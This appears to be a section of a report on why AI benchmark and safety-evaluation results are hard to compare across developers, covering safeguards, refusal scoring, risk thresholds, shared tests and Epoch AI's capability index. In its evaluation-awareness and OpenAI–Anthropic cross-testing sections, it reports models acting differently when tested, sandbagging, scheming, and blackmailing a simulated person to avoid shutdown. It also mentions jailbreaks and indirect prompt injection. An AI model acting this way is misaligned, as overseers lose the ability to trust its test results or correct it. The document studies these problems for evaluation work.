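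### Changing the questions without losing the series

A tester that replaces questions can still show progress over time by running older models on the new version of the test. For example, a tester might have a 200-question test on which model E scored 60% and model F scored 80%. The tester keeps 50 of the questions, writes 150 harder ones and runs both models again, along with a new model, G.

| | Version 1 (200 questions) | The 50 shared questions | The 150 new questions | Version 2 (all 200) |
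|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 60% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Model F | 80% | 80% | 64% | 68% |
| Model G | Not run | 86% | 71% | 75% |

A chart that joined the old scores to the new one would run from 60% to 80% to 75%, making model G look worse than model F, even though G scored 7 points higher than F on version 2. No fixed adjustment would have corrected the chart, because model E scored 15 points lower on version 2 than on the old version, while model F scored 12 points lower.

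Testers cannot always rerun old models, because developers withdraw them. If model E were no longer available, the tester could still use its stored answers to compare it with model G on the 50 shared questions. Model G solved 43 of them and model E solved 30, a clear difference. But model F solved 40, and a gap of three questions is too small to show which of F and G is better. Shared questions are also more likely to have leaked, because they are older. If model G had led model F by much more on the shared questions than on the new ones, the tester would have reason to suspect a leak.

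The tester should also publish both versions for a time, with scores on each for as many models as possible. Readers can then see whether a change in the ranking came from a new model or from the new questions.

Epoch AI has used several of these methods. When it found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it adjusted the scores without repeating the whole test. One fault was in the marking, so it marked the stored answers again. The other was in the problem itself, so it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. It also changed the version number.

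The larger revision in June 2026 left 203 of the remaining 338 problems unchanged. Epoch AI gave the new edition its own page and kept the old page online, marked as old. Researchers could use the unchanged problems to compare old runs with new ones, but only Epoch AI can do this for the private problems, unless it publishes each model's result on each problem.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that testers use each design carefully. "Gaming" here includes preparation for a test's format, which hiding the questions does not prevent.

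| Design | Repeatability | Resistance to contamination | Resistance to gaming | Comparability over time | Cost to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | High: anyone can rerun it | Low, and falls with age | Low | Good at first, then weakened by leaks | Low |
| Public with a held-out part | High for the public part only | High for the held-out part if no developer has it | Medium | Good while the held-out part stays secret | Medium |
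| Semi-private | Low: only the owner can rerun it in full | Medium: depends on how companies treat the questions | Medium | Medium: exposure grows with each test | High |
| Fully private, run offline | Low: only the owner can rerun it | Very high | Medium | Good, but leaves out most commercial models | High |
| Dated or rolling | High once the questions are public | High for new questions, then falls | Medium | Low unless the tester reruns old models | High: needs new questions and repeat runs |

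## Comparing safety evaluations between developers

Developers want high scores on tests of programming or mathematics, but a low score suits them better on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because they can then release the model with fewer restrictions. Weak elicitation, which is testing that fails to draw out a model's full ability, lowers scores on both kinds of test, but developers have a commercial reason to correct it only on the programming and mathematics tests.

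Safety tests also measure two different things. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a model could help to cause. Behaviour tests measure what the model does when a user asks for such help, or when it has an opportunity to deceive or disobey. A model that could plan a serious cyberattack but refuses nearly every request to do so would look alarming on the first kind of test and reassuring on the second.

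Outsiders can check less of this work than they can for ordinary benchmarks, since publishing the questions and answers could itself help an attacker.

### Refusals and safeguards

Suppose a tester asks two models 100 questions about dangerous chemistry. Model H refuses 40 of them and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Model J refuses none and answers 60 correctly. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, model J leads by 60% to 45%. If the tester counts only the questions each model answered, model H leads by 75% to 60%. Without refusals, model H might have answered anywhere between 45 and 85 of the questions correctly, so neither scoring method shows which model could answer more of them.

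Testers can avoid this problem by removing the safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. For some tests, developers use a "helpful-only" version of the model with reduced safety training.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had always refused them. The refusal rate on one set of requests therefore ranged from close to zero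 to 100%, depending on the version.

System cards mix results from tests run with different safeguards. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. In those tests, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and refused malicious requests least often. For a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic used a helpful-only version. Google measured the cyber abilities of Gemini 4 Carbon without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). None of these tests measured the models as ordinary customers would use them.

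A product's name may reflect its safeguards more than its abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models, Claude Fable 5.1 is Claude Mythos 5.1 with additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could obtain if they failed. The article commends OpenAI for reporting both sets of results for its o1 model, but notes that it was less open about o3.

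Refusal rates can also go out of date. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts in three tiers of risk, and gives one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A reader who compared that model's launch results with a competitor's results from November could mistake a change in safeguards for a difference between models.

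A test with a single prompt may still be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a longer conversation, where a user can rephrase a request or approach it gradually. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic criticised refusal rates for this reason in a November 2026 paper and called for tests with several turns. Two developers could therefore report different refusal rates simply because one tested longer conversations.

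### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently, either by following the rules more carefully than it would in real use or by deliberately underperforming on a dangerous-capability test, which is known as sandbagging.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

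Newer models seem to recognise more often when they are being tested. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi concluded from Google's safety report on that model that evaluation awareness was much higher than before, but found mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists evaluation awareness among the behaviours that make safety testing harder in practice.

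A simple calculation shows how it could distort a comparison. If a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary cases, recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r)m

Suppose model K misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases and recognises 10% of tests, while model L misbehaves in 5% and recognises 80%. If both behave well whenever they recognise a test, the tester will measure misbehaviour rates of 1.8% for model K and 1.0% for model L, so the worse model will look almost twice as safe. This is a simplification, since a model that recognises a test may still misbehave, or may behave worse because it believes nothing real is at stake.

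Testers do not know r, so they cannot correct for this exactly. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Counts from two developers are also hard to compare, because they depend on how realistic each developer's tests are and how much of the reasoning its testers can read.

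### Biological risk in three system cards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all assess whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, but their autumn 2026 reports on three leading models organised that assessment in different ways.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Separate groups for High and Critical capability, plus exploratory tests | A portfolio of tests covering known and novel weapons | Separate assessments of critical and tracked capability levels, plus static tests |
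| Safeguards | SecureBio tested versions with and without them | Released with the expanded biological safeguards used for Claude Fable 5.1 | Separate tests of whether they withstand attack |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 | Critical and tracked capability levels |

OpenAI describes the layout of its tests in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Google does the same in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

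The tasks differ too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests of OpenAI's model. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for this test, so the model cannot have seen the answers in published work. With only 21 results, however, a few lucky estimates could noticeably change the score. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can develop new methods in computational biology, and scores accuracy and novelty separately. In the third test, by Sequitur Research, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

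Developers need new tasks because the older ones are becoming less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about leading models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which the researchers expect to be the most relevant to real risks.

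Developers also judge results against different reference points. Anthropic based its conclusion partly on a comparison showing that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, and partly on whether the model could replace scarce human experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls comparison with an earlier model a relative capability assessment. This method takes fewer resources than a new study with people, but any mistake in judging the earlier model carries over to the new one.

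The choice of earlier model for comparison can make a new model look better. In thezvi's reading, Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case concerned sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than biology.

### High, CB-1 and critical capability levels

Developers use these tests to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which then determines the safeguards it needs. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology and chemistry. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The labels look like grades, but each company defined its own:

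- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets High at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Critical covers help for experts in developing highly dangerous new threats, or a model that can complete the whole process itself.
- Anthropic's CB-1 concerns the synthesis of weapons that already exist, and CB-2 the synthesis of novel ones.
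- Google's framework of September 2025 sets its critical capability level by the severity of the harm that could follow if a model helped people with low to medium resources.

High and CB-1 both concern known weapons, but this does not make them equivalent. A model that gives considerable help to a small trained team but very little to a novice could cross Google's level without reaching High. The two companies also use "critical" differently, so a reader can't match their levels by name. OpenAI's "Critical" is the level above High, whereas Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability level" as the general name for a type of threshold.

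Even within one company, the same label can cover different abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out entirely new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

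Developers also differ in how they decide that a model has crossed a threshold. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. Where staff weigh several kinds of evidence, a cautious company may decide that a model has reached a threshold on results that another would consider inconclusive. Anthropic says it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is consistent with such caution. A higher label may therefore mean that the model is more dangerous, the threshold is lower or the developer is more cautious.

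Thresholds also change over time. Anthropic updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2) before its August 2026 Risk Report, so verdicts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Developers disagree partly about what counts as additional risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, with baselines that move as other models and tools improve. A fixed baseline is consistent, but may hold back a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows risk to build up gradually, because each new model adds only a little to what is already available. The Forum, an industry body whose members include the three developers, considered the choice unresolved.

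### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

Readers could interpret these differences more easily if developers described their tests in the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a 28-item checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations, for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The checklist covers the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and marked, how the model's capabilities were elicited, the results, human or other baselines, and the conclusions drawn.

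Under the standard, a developer may leave hazardous details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. Readers still cannot see the questions, but they no longer have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

Three researchers who had helped to write STREAM then applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have overturned its conclusions.

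The examples of best practice came from different reports. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

All three developers used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses. Only Google reported confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two gave. OpenAI and Google also used an early edition with slightly different questions.

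The answer format mattered just as much. OpenAI asked its models to choose one correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who found o1's 59% in one document and o3's 44% in another would have wrongly ranked o1 above o3.

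The researchers themselves compared scores from different versions of a test when they added human experts' scores to Google's chart. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT than Gemini had, so the comparison on that test favours Gemini.

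The three developers were already among the most open. They published these reports before STREAM existed, so the check measures how far their practice was from a new standard and can't show that they ignored one. The ratings also required judgement, and two researchers usually rated each test separately, settled disagreements in a group and sent the results to the companies for comment. A poor test can still get a good rating if the developer described it clearly.

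### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published their findings in August.

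In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did well when a user's instructions conflicted with those of the company deploying the model. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Results on scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal against instructions, were mixed.

The fourth area was hallucination, the invention of false facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Which company did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The models also could not browse the web, so the results do not show how often users of the finished products would encounter invented facts.

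Anthropic examined behaviour such as sycophancy, cooperation with misuse and self-preservation. It judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In some artificial scenarios, models from both companies tried to blackmail a simulated person to avoid being shut down.

The two sets of results do not support a ranking of the models. The companies tested different behaviours with different scenarios and graders, and each knew its own models far better than its competitor's. Anthropic's tests might have been more likely to expose the weaknesses it had learned to look for in Claude. OpenAI did not aim for an exact like-for-like comparison. Because some safeguards were off, the findings also apply more to the models than to the products.

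Each company in the exercise tested models from both, so readers could compare Claude and o3 on the same test under broadly similar conditions, which system cards seldom allow. The results became dated quickly because OpenAI released GPT-5 after the testing but before the two companies published.

### Shared safety tests

An outside organisation can run the same test on every developer's model. The industry consortium MLCommons released one such test, AILuminate, in December 2024, covering everyday hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. MLCommons depends on support from its members, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it has graded models from all three.

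The first version had more than 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Developers can practise on one part of the prompt set, and MLCommons keeps the other part hidden for official results. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and MLCommons does not give developers access to those judges.

An MLCommons grade depends on how the model compares with a reference system of small open models. If the reference system broke the rules on 2% of prompts, a model that did so on between 1% and 3% would be "Good", and one below 1% would be "Very Good". "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1%. The grades are easy for a buyer to understand, but most of them would shift if MLCommons replaced the reference models. They also hide differences within a band. In this example, a model that broke the rules on 2.9% of prompts would be "Good", as would one that did so almost three times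 less often, on 1%.

DualChem, from October 2026, covers chemistry, a narrower and more dangerous subject. Scale AI built it with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the two work under a cooperative research agreement, and the government chose the subject. Scale sells testing services to companies and governments, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025, so it has commercial ties to developers.

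The benchmark has 600 held-out questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. At a score of 67%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the test is large enough to distinguish models whose scores differ by 5 points or more.

Scale also compared the models' judgement of each question with that of experts, and the two often disagreed about how dangerous a question was. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer that reported only its model's accuracy on DualChem would leave out this finding, which is at least as important for safety as accuracy.

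Gray Swan, a security company, followed in December 2026 with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The company sells private testing to the developers whose models it scores in public, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings rigorous enough to cite in a system card. The income pays for expertise that a public tester might struggle to afford, but it also gives Gray Swan a reason to stay on good terms with its customers.

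Google used Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Help Net Security reported that none of the attacks succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% had succeeded against Argon. A model that resists every attack in a fixed set may still fail against a new one.

### A draft severity scale for jailbreaks

Developers and outside testers regularly find jailbreaks, but they have described their seriousness in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common rating for those that help with cyberattacks, modelled on the system that security teams use for software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

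- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
- Capability scope is the range of attacks the jailbreak works for.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and human guidance the attacker needs.
- Ease of discovery is how easily an attacker could find the technique.

The first two measure severity and the others measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. "Critical" here describes a jailbreak, so it doesn't match how either OpenAI or Google uses the word for a model.

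If developers adopted the scale, they could compare the jailbreaks found in one another's models during the same period. Comparisons over time would be harder because the baseline for capability gain changes. For example, if a company released a powerful open model that carried out cyberattacks without any jailbreak, a jailbreak of another company's model would add less to what attackers can do. Its rating could then fall even though nobody had fixed it. A lower rating may be reasonable for a security team deciding what to repair first, but it would not prove that safeguards had improved.

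The Forum invited comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then. Its founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies would set the scale for faults in their own products.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Even a shared test with careful marking may measure the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argued that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. They combined each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with it. Scores on some well-known safety tests correlated closely with capability, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, but scores on others, such as tests of sycophancy, did not.

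If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can present capability gains as progress in safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. A comparison between developers then mostly shows whose model is larger or better trained. The researchers recommended that benchmark creators report how closely safety scores correlate with capability and look for measures that improve independently of it.

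The objection is weaker for dangerous-capability tests. A score on the VCT should rise as models learn more virology, because the test is meant to detect that knowledge. The score does not measure how safely the model behaves. A safety improvement can also be valuable even when it correlates with capability. A more capable model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer for the person asking, even if its developer did no separate work on safety.

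Later results support the objection for only some tests. Scores on the bias test BBQ do seem to track reasoning ability, but the weak relation that Desai and colleagues found between many safety tests would be surprising if they all measured general capability. AILuminate's first results also did not follow the usual ranking by ability, as Google's small Gemma 2 9B earned "Very Good" and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o earned "Good". In DualChem, too, models' ability to recognise a dangerous question did not make them careful about answering it. Each safety benchmark therefore has to be checked to see whether it adds anything to a capability score.

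### Published benchmarks and internal decisions

Developers might not use published safety benchmarks to make decisions at all. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such benchmarks in universities or companies. The interviewees thought benchmarks would ideally guide improvement and allow comparison across the industry. One also hoped benchmarks would hold developers accountable to a standard they had not written.

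Some interviewees did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had published a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether model developers had adopted it. For real decisions, interviewees in industry relied on internal methods, including deliberate attacks on the model, usage records and user feedback. Another interviewee suspected that companies published safety benchmarks partly for publicity, since a bad score has no particular consequences.

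The interviewees also said it was hard to agree on the right answers. One had worked on mental health, where even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm and needed several rounds of discussion and marking. Some interviewees saw this disagreement as a fault to reduce. Others thought it reflected real differences in what people consider safe, in which case a single score would hide whose view the benchmark had adopted. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed some uncertainty about how to label their questions.

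Five interviews can't show how common any of this is, especially as the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and social media. The interviewees worked mainly on mental health, well-being, bias, toxicity and evaluation methods. Practice may differ for biological weapons, where Anthropic uses an outside benchmark, the VCT, in a formal decision. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the VCT as part of its CB-1 evaluation.

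## Putting results from different tests on one scale

Linking uses statistics to place scores from different tests on one scale. Exam boards can compare candidates who sat different papers in this way if they know how much harder one paper was than the other. Linking could also make it easier to compare AI models whose developers report different benchmarks. However, it takes the scores as given, so it cannot correct one that came from leaked questions or an unsuitable harness.

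### Capability and difficulty

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work, and Epoch AI now uses the method for its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

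expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73% on an easy test with a difficulty of 0, so its capability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Model Y scores 50% on a hard test with a difficulty of 2, so its capability is 2. Model Y ranks higher, although its score is 23 points lower. The formula also predicts that model Y would score 88% on the easy test and model X 27% on the hard one.

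Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that are equally difficult, at 145.4 on the index's scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A 10-point lead on WeirdML represents a larger difference in capability than a 10-point lead on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but only over a narrow range, and it saturates sooner.

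### Models that took both tests

The example with models X and Y assumed that the tests' difficulties were known, but nobody could work them out from the two scores alone. If the hard test had a difficulty of 0.5 instead of 2, model Y's capability would also be 0.5 and model X would rank higher. Both difficulty values fit the scores perfectly. Results from a hundred more models would not help to choose between them if each model had taken only one of the tests.

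A model that took both tests lets us put their results on one scale. Suppose model Z scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Its score on the easy test puts its capability at 2, so the hard test's difficulty must also be 2. Model Y also scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is 2 as well.

With only one bridge, any error in its scores affects every comparison between the two tests. If an API provider had cut off some of model Z's answers on the easy test and lowered its score to 82%, the tester would estimate both the hard test's difficulty and model Y's capability at 1.5. The tester also needs at least two bridges of different capability to find the hard test's slope. If model Y had scored 60% on that test, the tester would need the slope to convert its 10-point lead over model Z into a difference in capability.

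Developers' own tests are usually hard to link to other tests, because no other developer's models take them. Two developers' private tests could still be linked indirectly if each developer published results for several of its models on its private test and on the same public benchmarks. But the link would depend entirely on each developer's own models, which it may have prepared for the private test. OpenAI made GDPval easier to link by testing competitors' models and publishing some of the tasks, and Epoch AI now includes GDPval in its index.

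According to a third-party summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic made a private version of the index by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding its own tests. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both versions use the same method and name, because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

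### How Epoch AI calculates the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations. From these scores it estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. It uses least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

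The scores do not determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model's index score has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores.

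Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its capability.

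Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on scores that developers reported.

Epoch AI adjusts some scores before it uses them:

- For tests on which guessing earns marks, it rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero. On GPQA Diamond, with four options per question, 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73%.
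- For tests with a known share of faulty questions, it rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. It puts the error rate in the old edition of FrontierMath's easier tiers at 43%, so a score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%. This assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty question.
- If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different levels of reasoning effort or different API providers, it uses the highest. This avoids penalising a model for a bad provider, but gives a small advantage to models that testers have run in many settings.

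The adjustments do not remove differences in procedure. External leaderboards often use different harnesses for different models on the same benchmark, and the formula counts any resulting difference in scores as a difference in capability.

### Uncertainty in the index

A single benchmark places a model on the scale only roughly. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows how to calculate the precision from a benchmark's slope, its difficulty and its noise, which is how far actual scores scatter around predicted ones. Suppose scores near 50% typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points. By Epoch AI's formulas, the typical error in a model's position would then be about 1.9 index points for a 50% score on ARC-AGI and about 5 for a 50% score on WeirdML. For a 95% score on ARC-AGI, it would be 4.4 index points, because the curve is nearly flat there.

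Combining many benchmarks reduces the error, but the leading models are still hard to separate. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap of 0.8 points equals about three weeks of progress. The two models may still differ even though their intervals overlap, because errors in the benchmarks' estimated difficulties may affect both scores in the same way. With the Bayesian method, a better check is to count how often one model scores higher across all the plausible sets of values.

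The two models that fix the scale have no interval. Intervals are much wider for older models that score far below them. LLaMA-7B, from 2023, scores 96, with an interval from 86 to 103. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A model like LLaMA-7B would fail almost every task hard enough to challenge Claude Fable 5.2, so comparing the two relies on a chain of models and benchmarks in between.

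A model's index score can also change when nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 in the table and 162 in a separate Epoch AI article. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are particularly uncertain. When most models score close to zero on a test, the formula tends to overestimate its difficulty, and the estimate could fall as stronger models take the test.

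Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. This depends partly on the chosen formula. The researchers also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, and it predicted benchmark results about as well as the curve did. The data therefore gave little reason to prefer either formula, though the two can space the same models differently.

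### The choice of benchmarks

To see how much the index depends on its benchmarks, the researchers randomly left some out and repeated the calculation 100 times. In the full data, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale. The repeated calculations gave a median of 0.54, and 95% of them fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated pace of overall progress is therefore fairly stable when some benchmarks are left out, but this test does not show how much individual models' positions on the index changed.

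Leaving out benchmarks at random also can't reveal a bias that most of them share. The original collection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. The index uses overall scores rather than individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information. Anyone who wants a different balance could apply the method to another set of benchmarks, if enough models have taken several of them.

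Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they report unflattering results too. Optimising for well-known benchmarks is harder to correct for. In a later version, Epoch AI adds that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

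### Conditions for exchangeable scores

Two models with the same index score should perform equally well on average across many benchmarks, but a score on one benchmark cannot necessarily substitute for a score on another. In 2000, the testing specialists Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five conditions that two tests must meet before their scores can be treated as interchangeable.

| Condition | What it requires | How AI benchmarks compare |
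|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | The index includes chess puzzles, story writing and programming |
| Equal reliability | Both tests are equally precise | GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and MMLU has 14,042 |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original | The index's formula meets this, but predictions by regression do not |
| Equity | Candidates have no reason to prefer one of the tests | Developers choose tests that suit their models |
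| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group of candidates it is based on | Conversions can differ between developers' models |

Converting a score to another scale and back should return the original score, a requirement that is easy to overlook. The index's developers used regression to predict how long a task each model could complete, on METR's measure, from its estimated capability. The predictions were good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). But the best line for predicting task length from capability is not the best line for predicting capability from task length. Converting a capability gap of 1 unit to task length with the first line, then back with the second, would give a gap of only about 0.85.

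Population invariance fails where developers' models have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, some Claude models scored higher than the index's formula predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. A table based on Claude models for converting SWE-bench scores into GeoBench scores would therefore underestimate a typical Gemini model's GeoBench score. The same problem weakens any link between private tests that depends on one developer's models.

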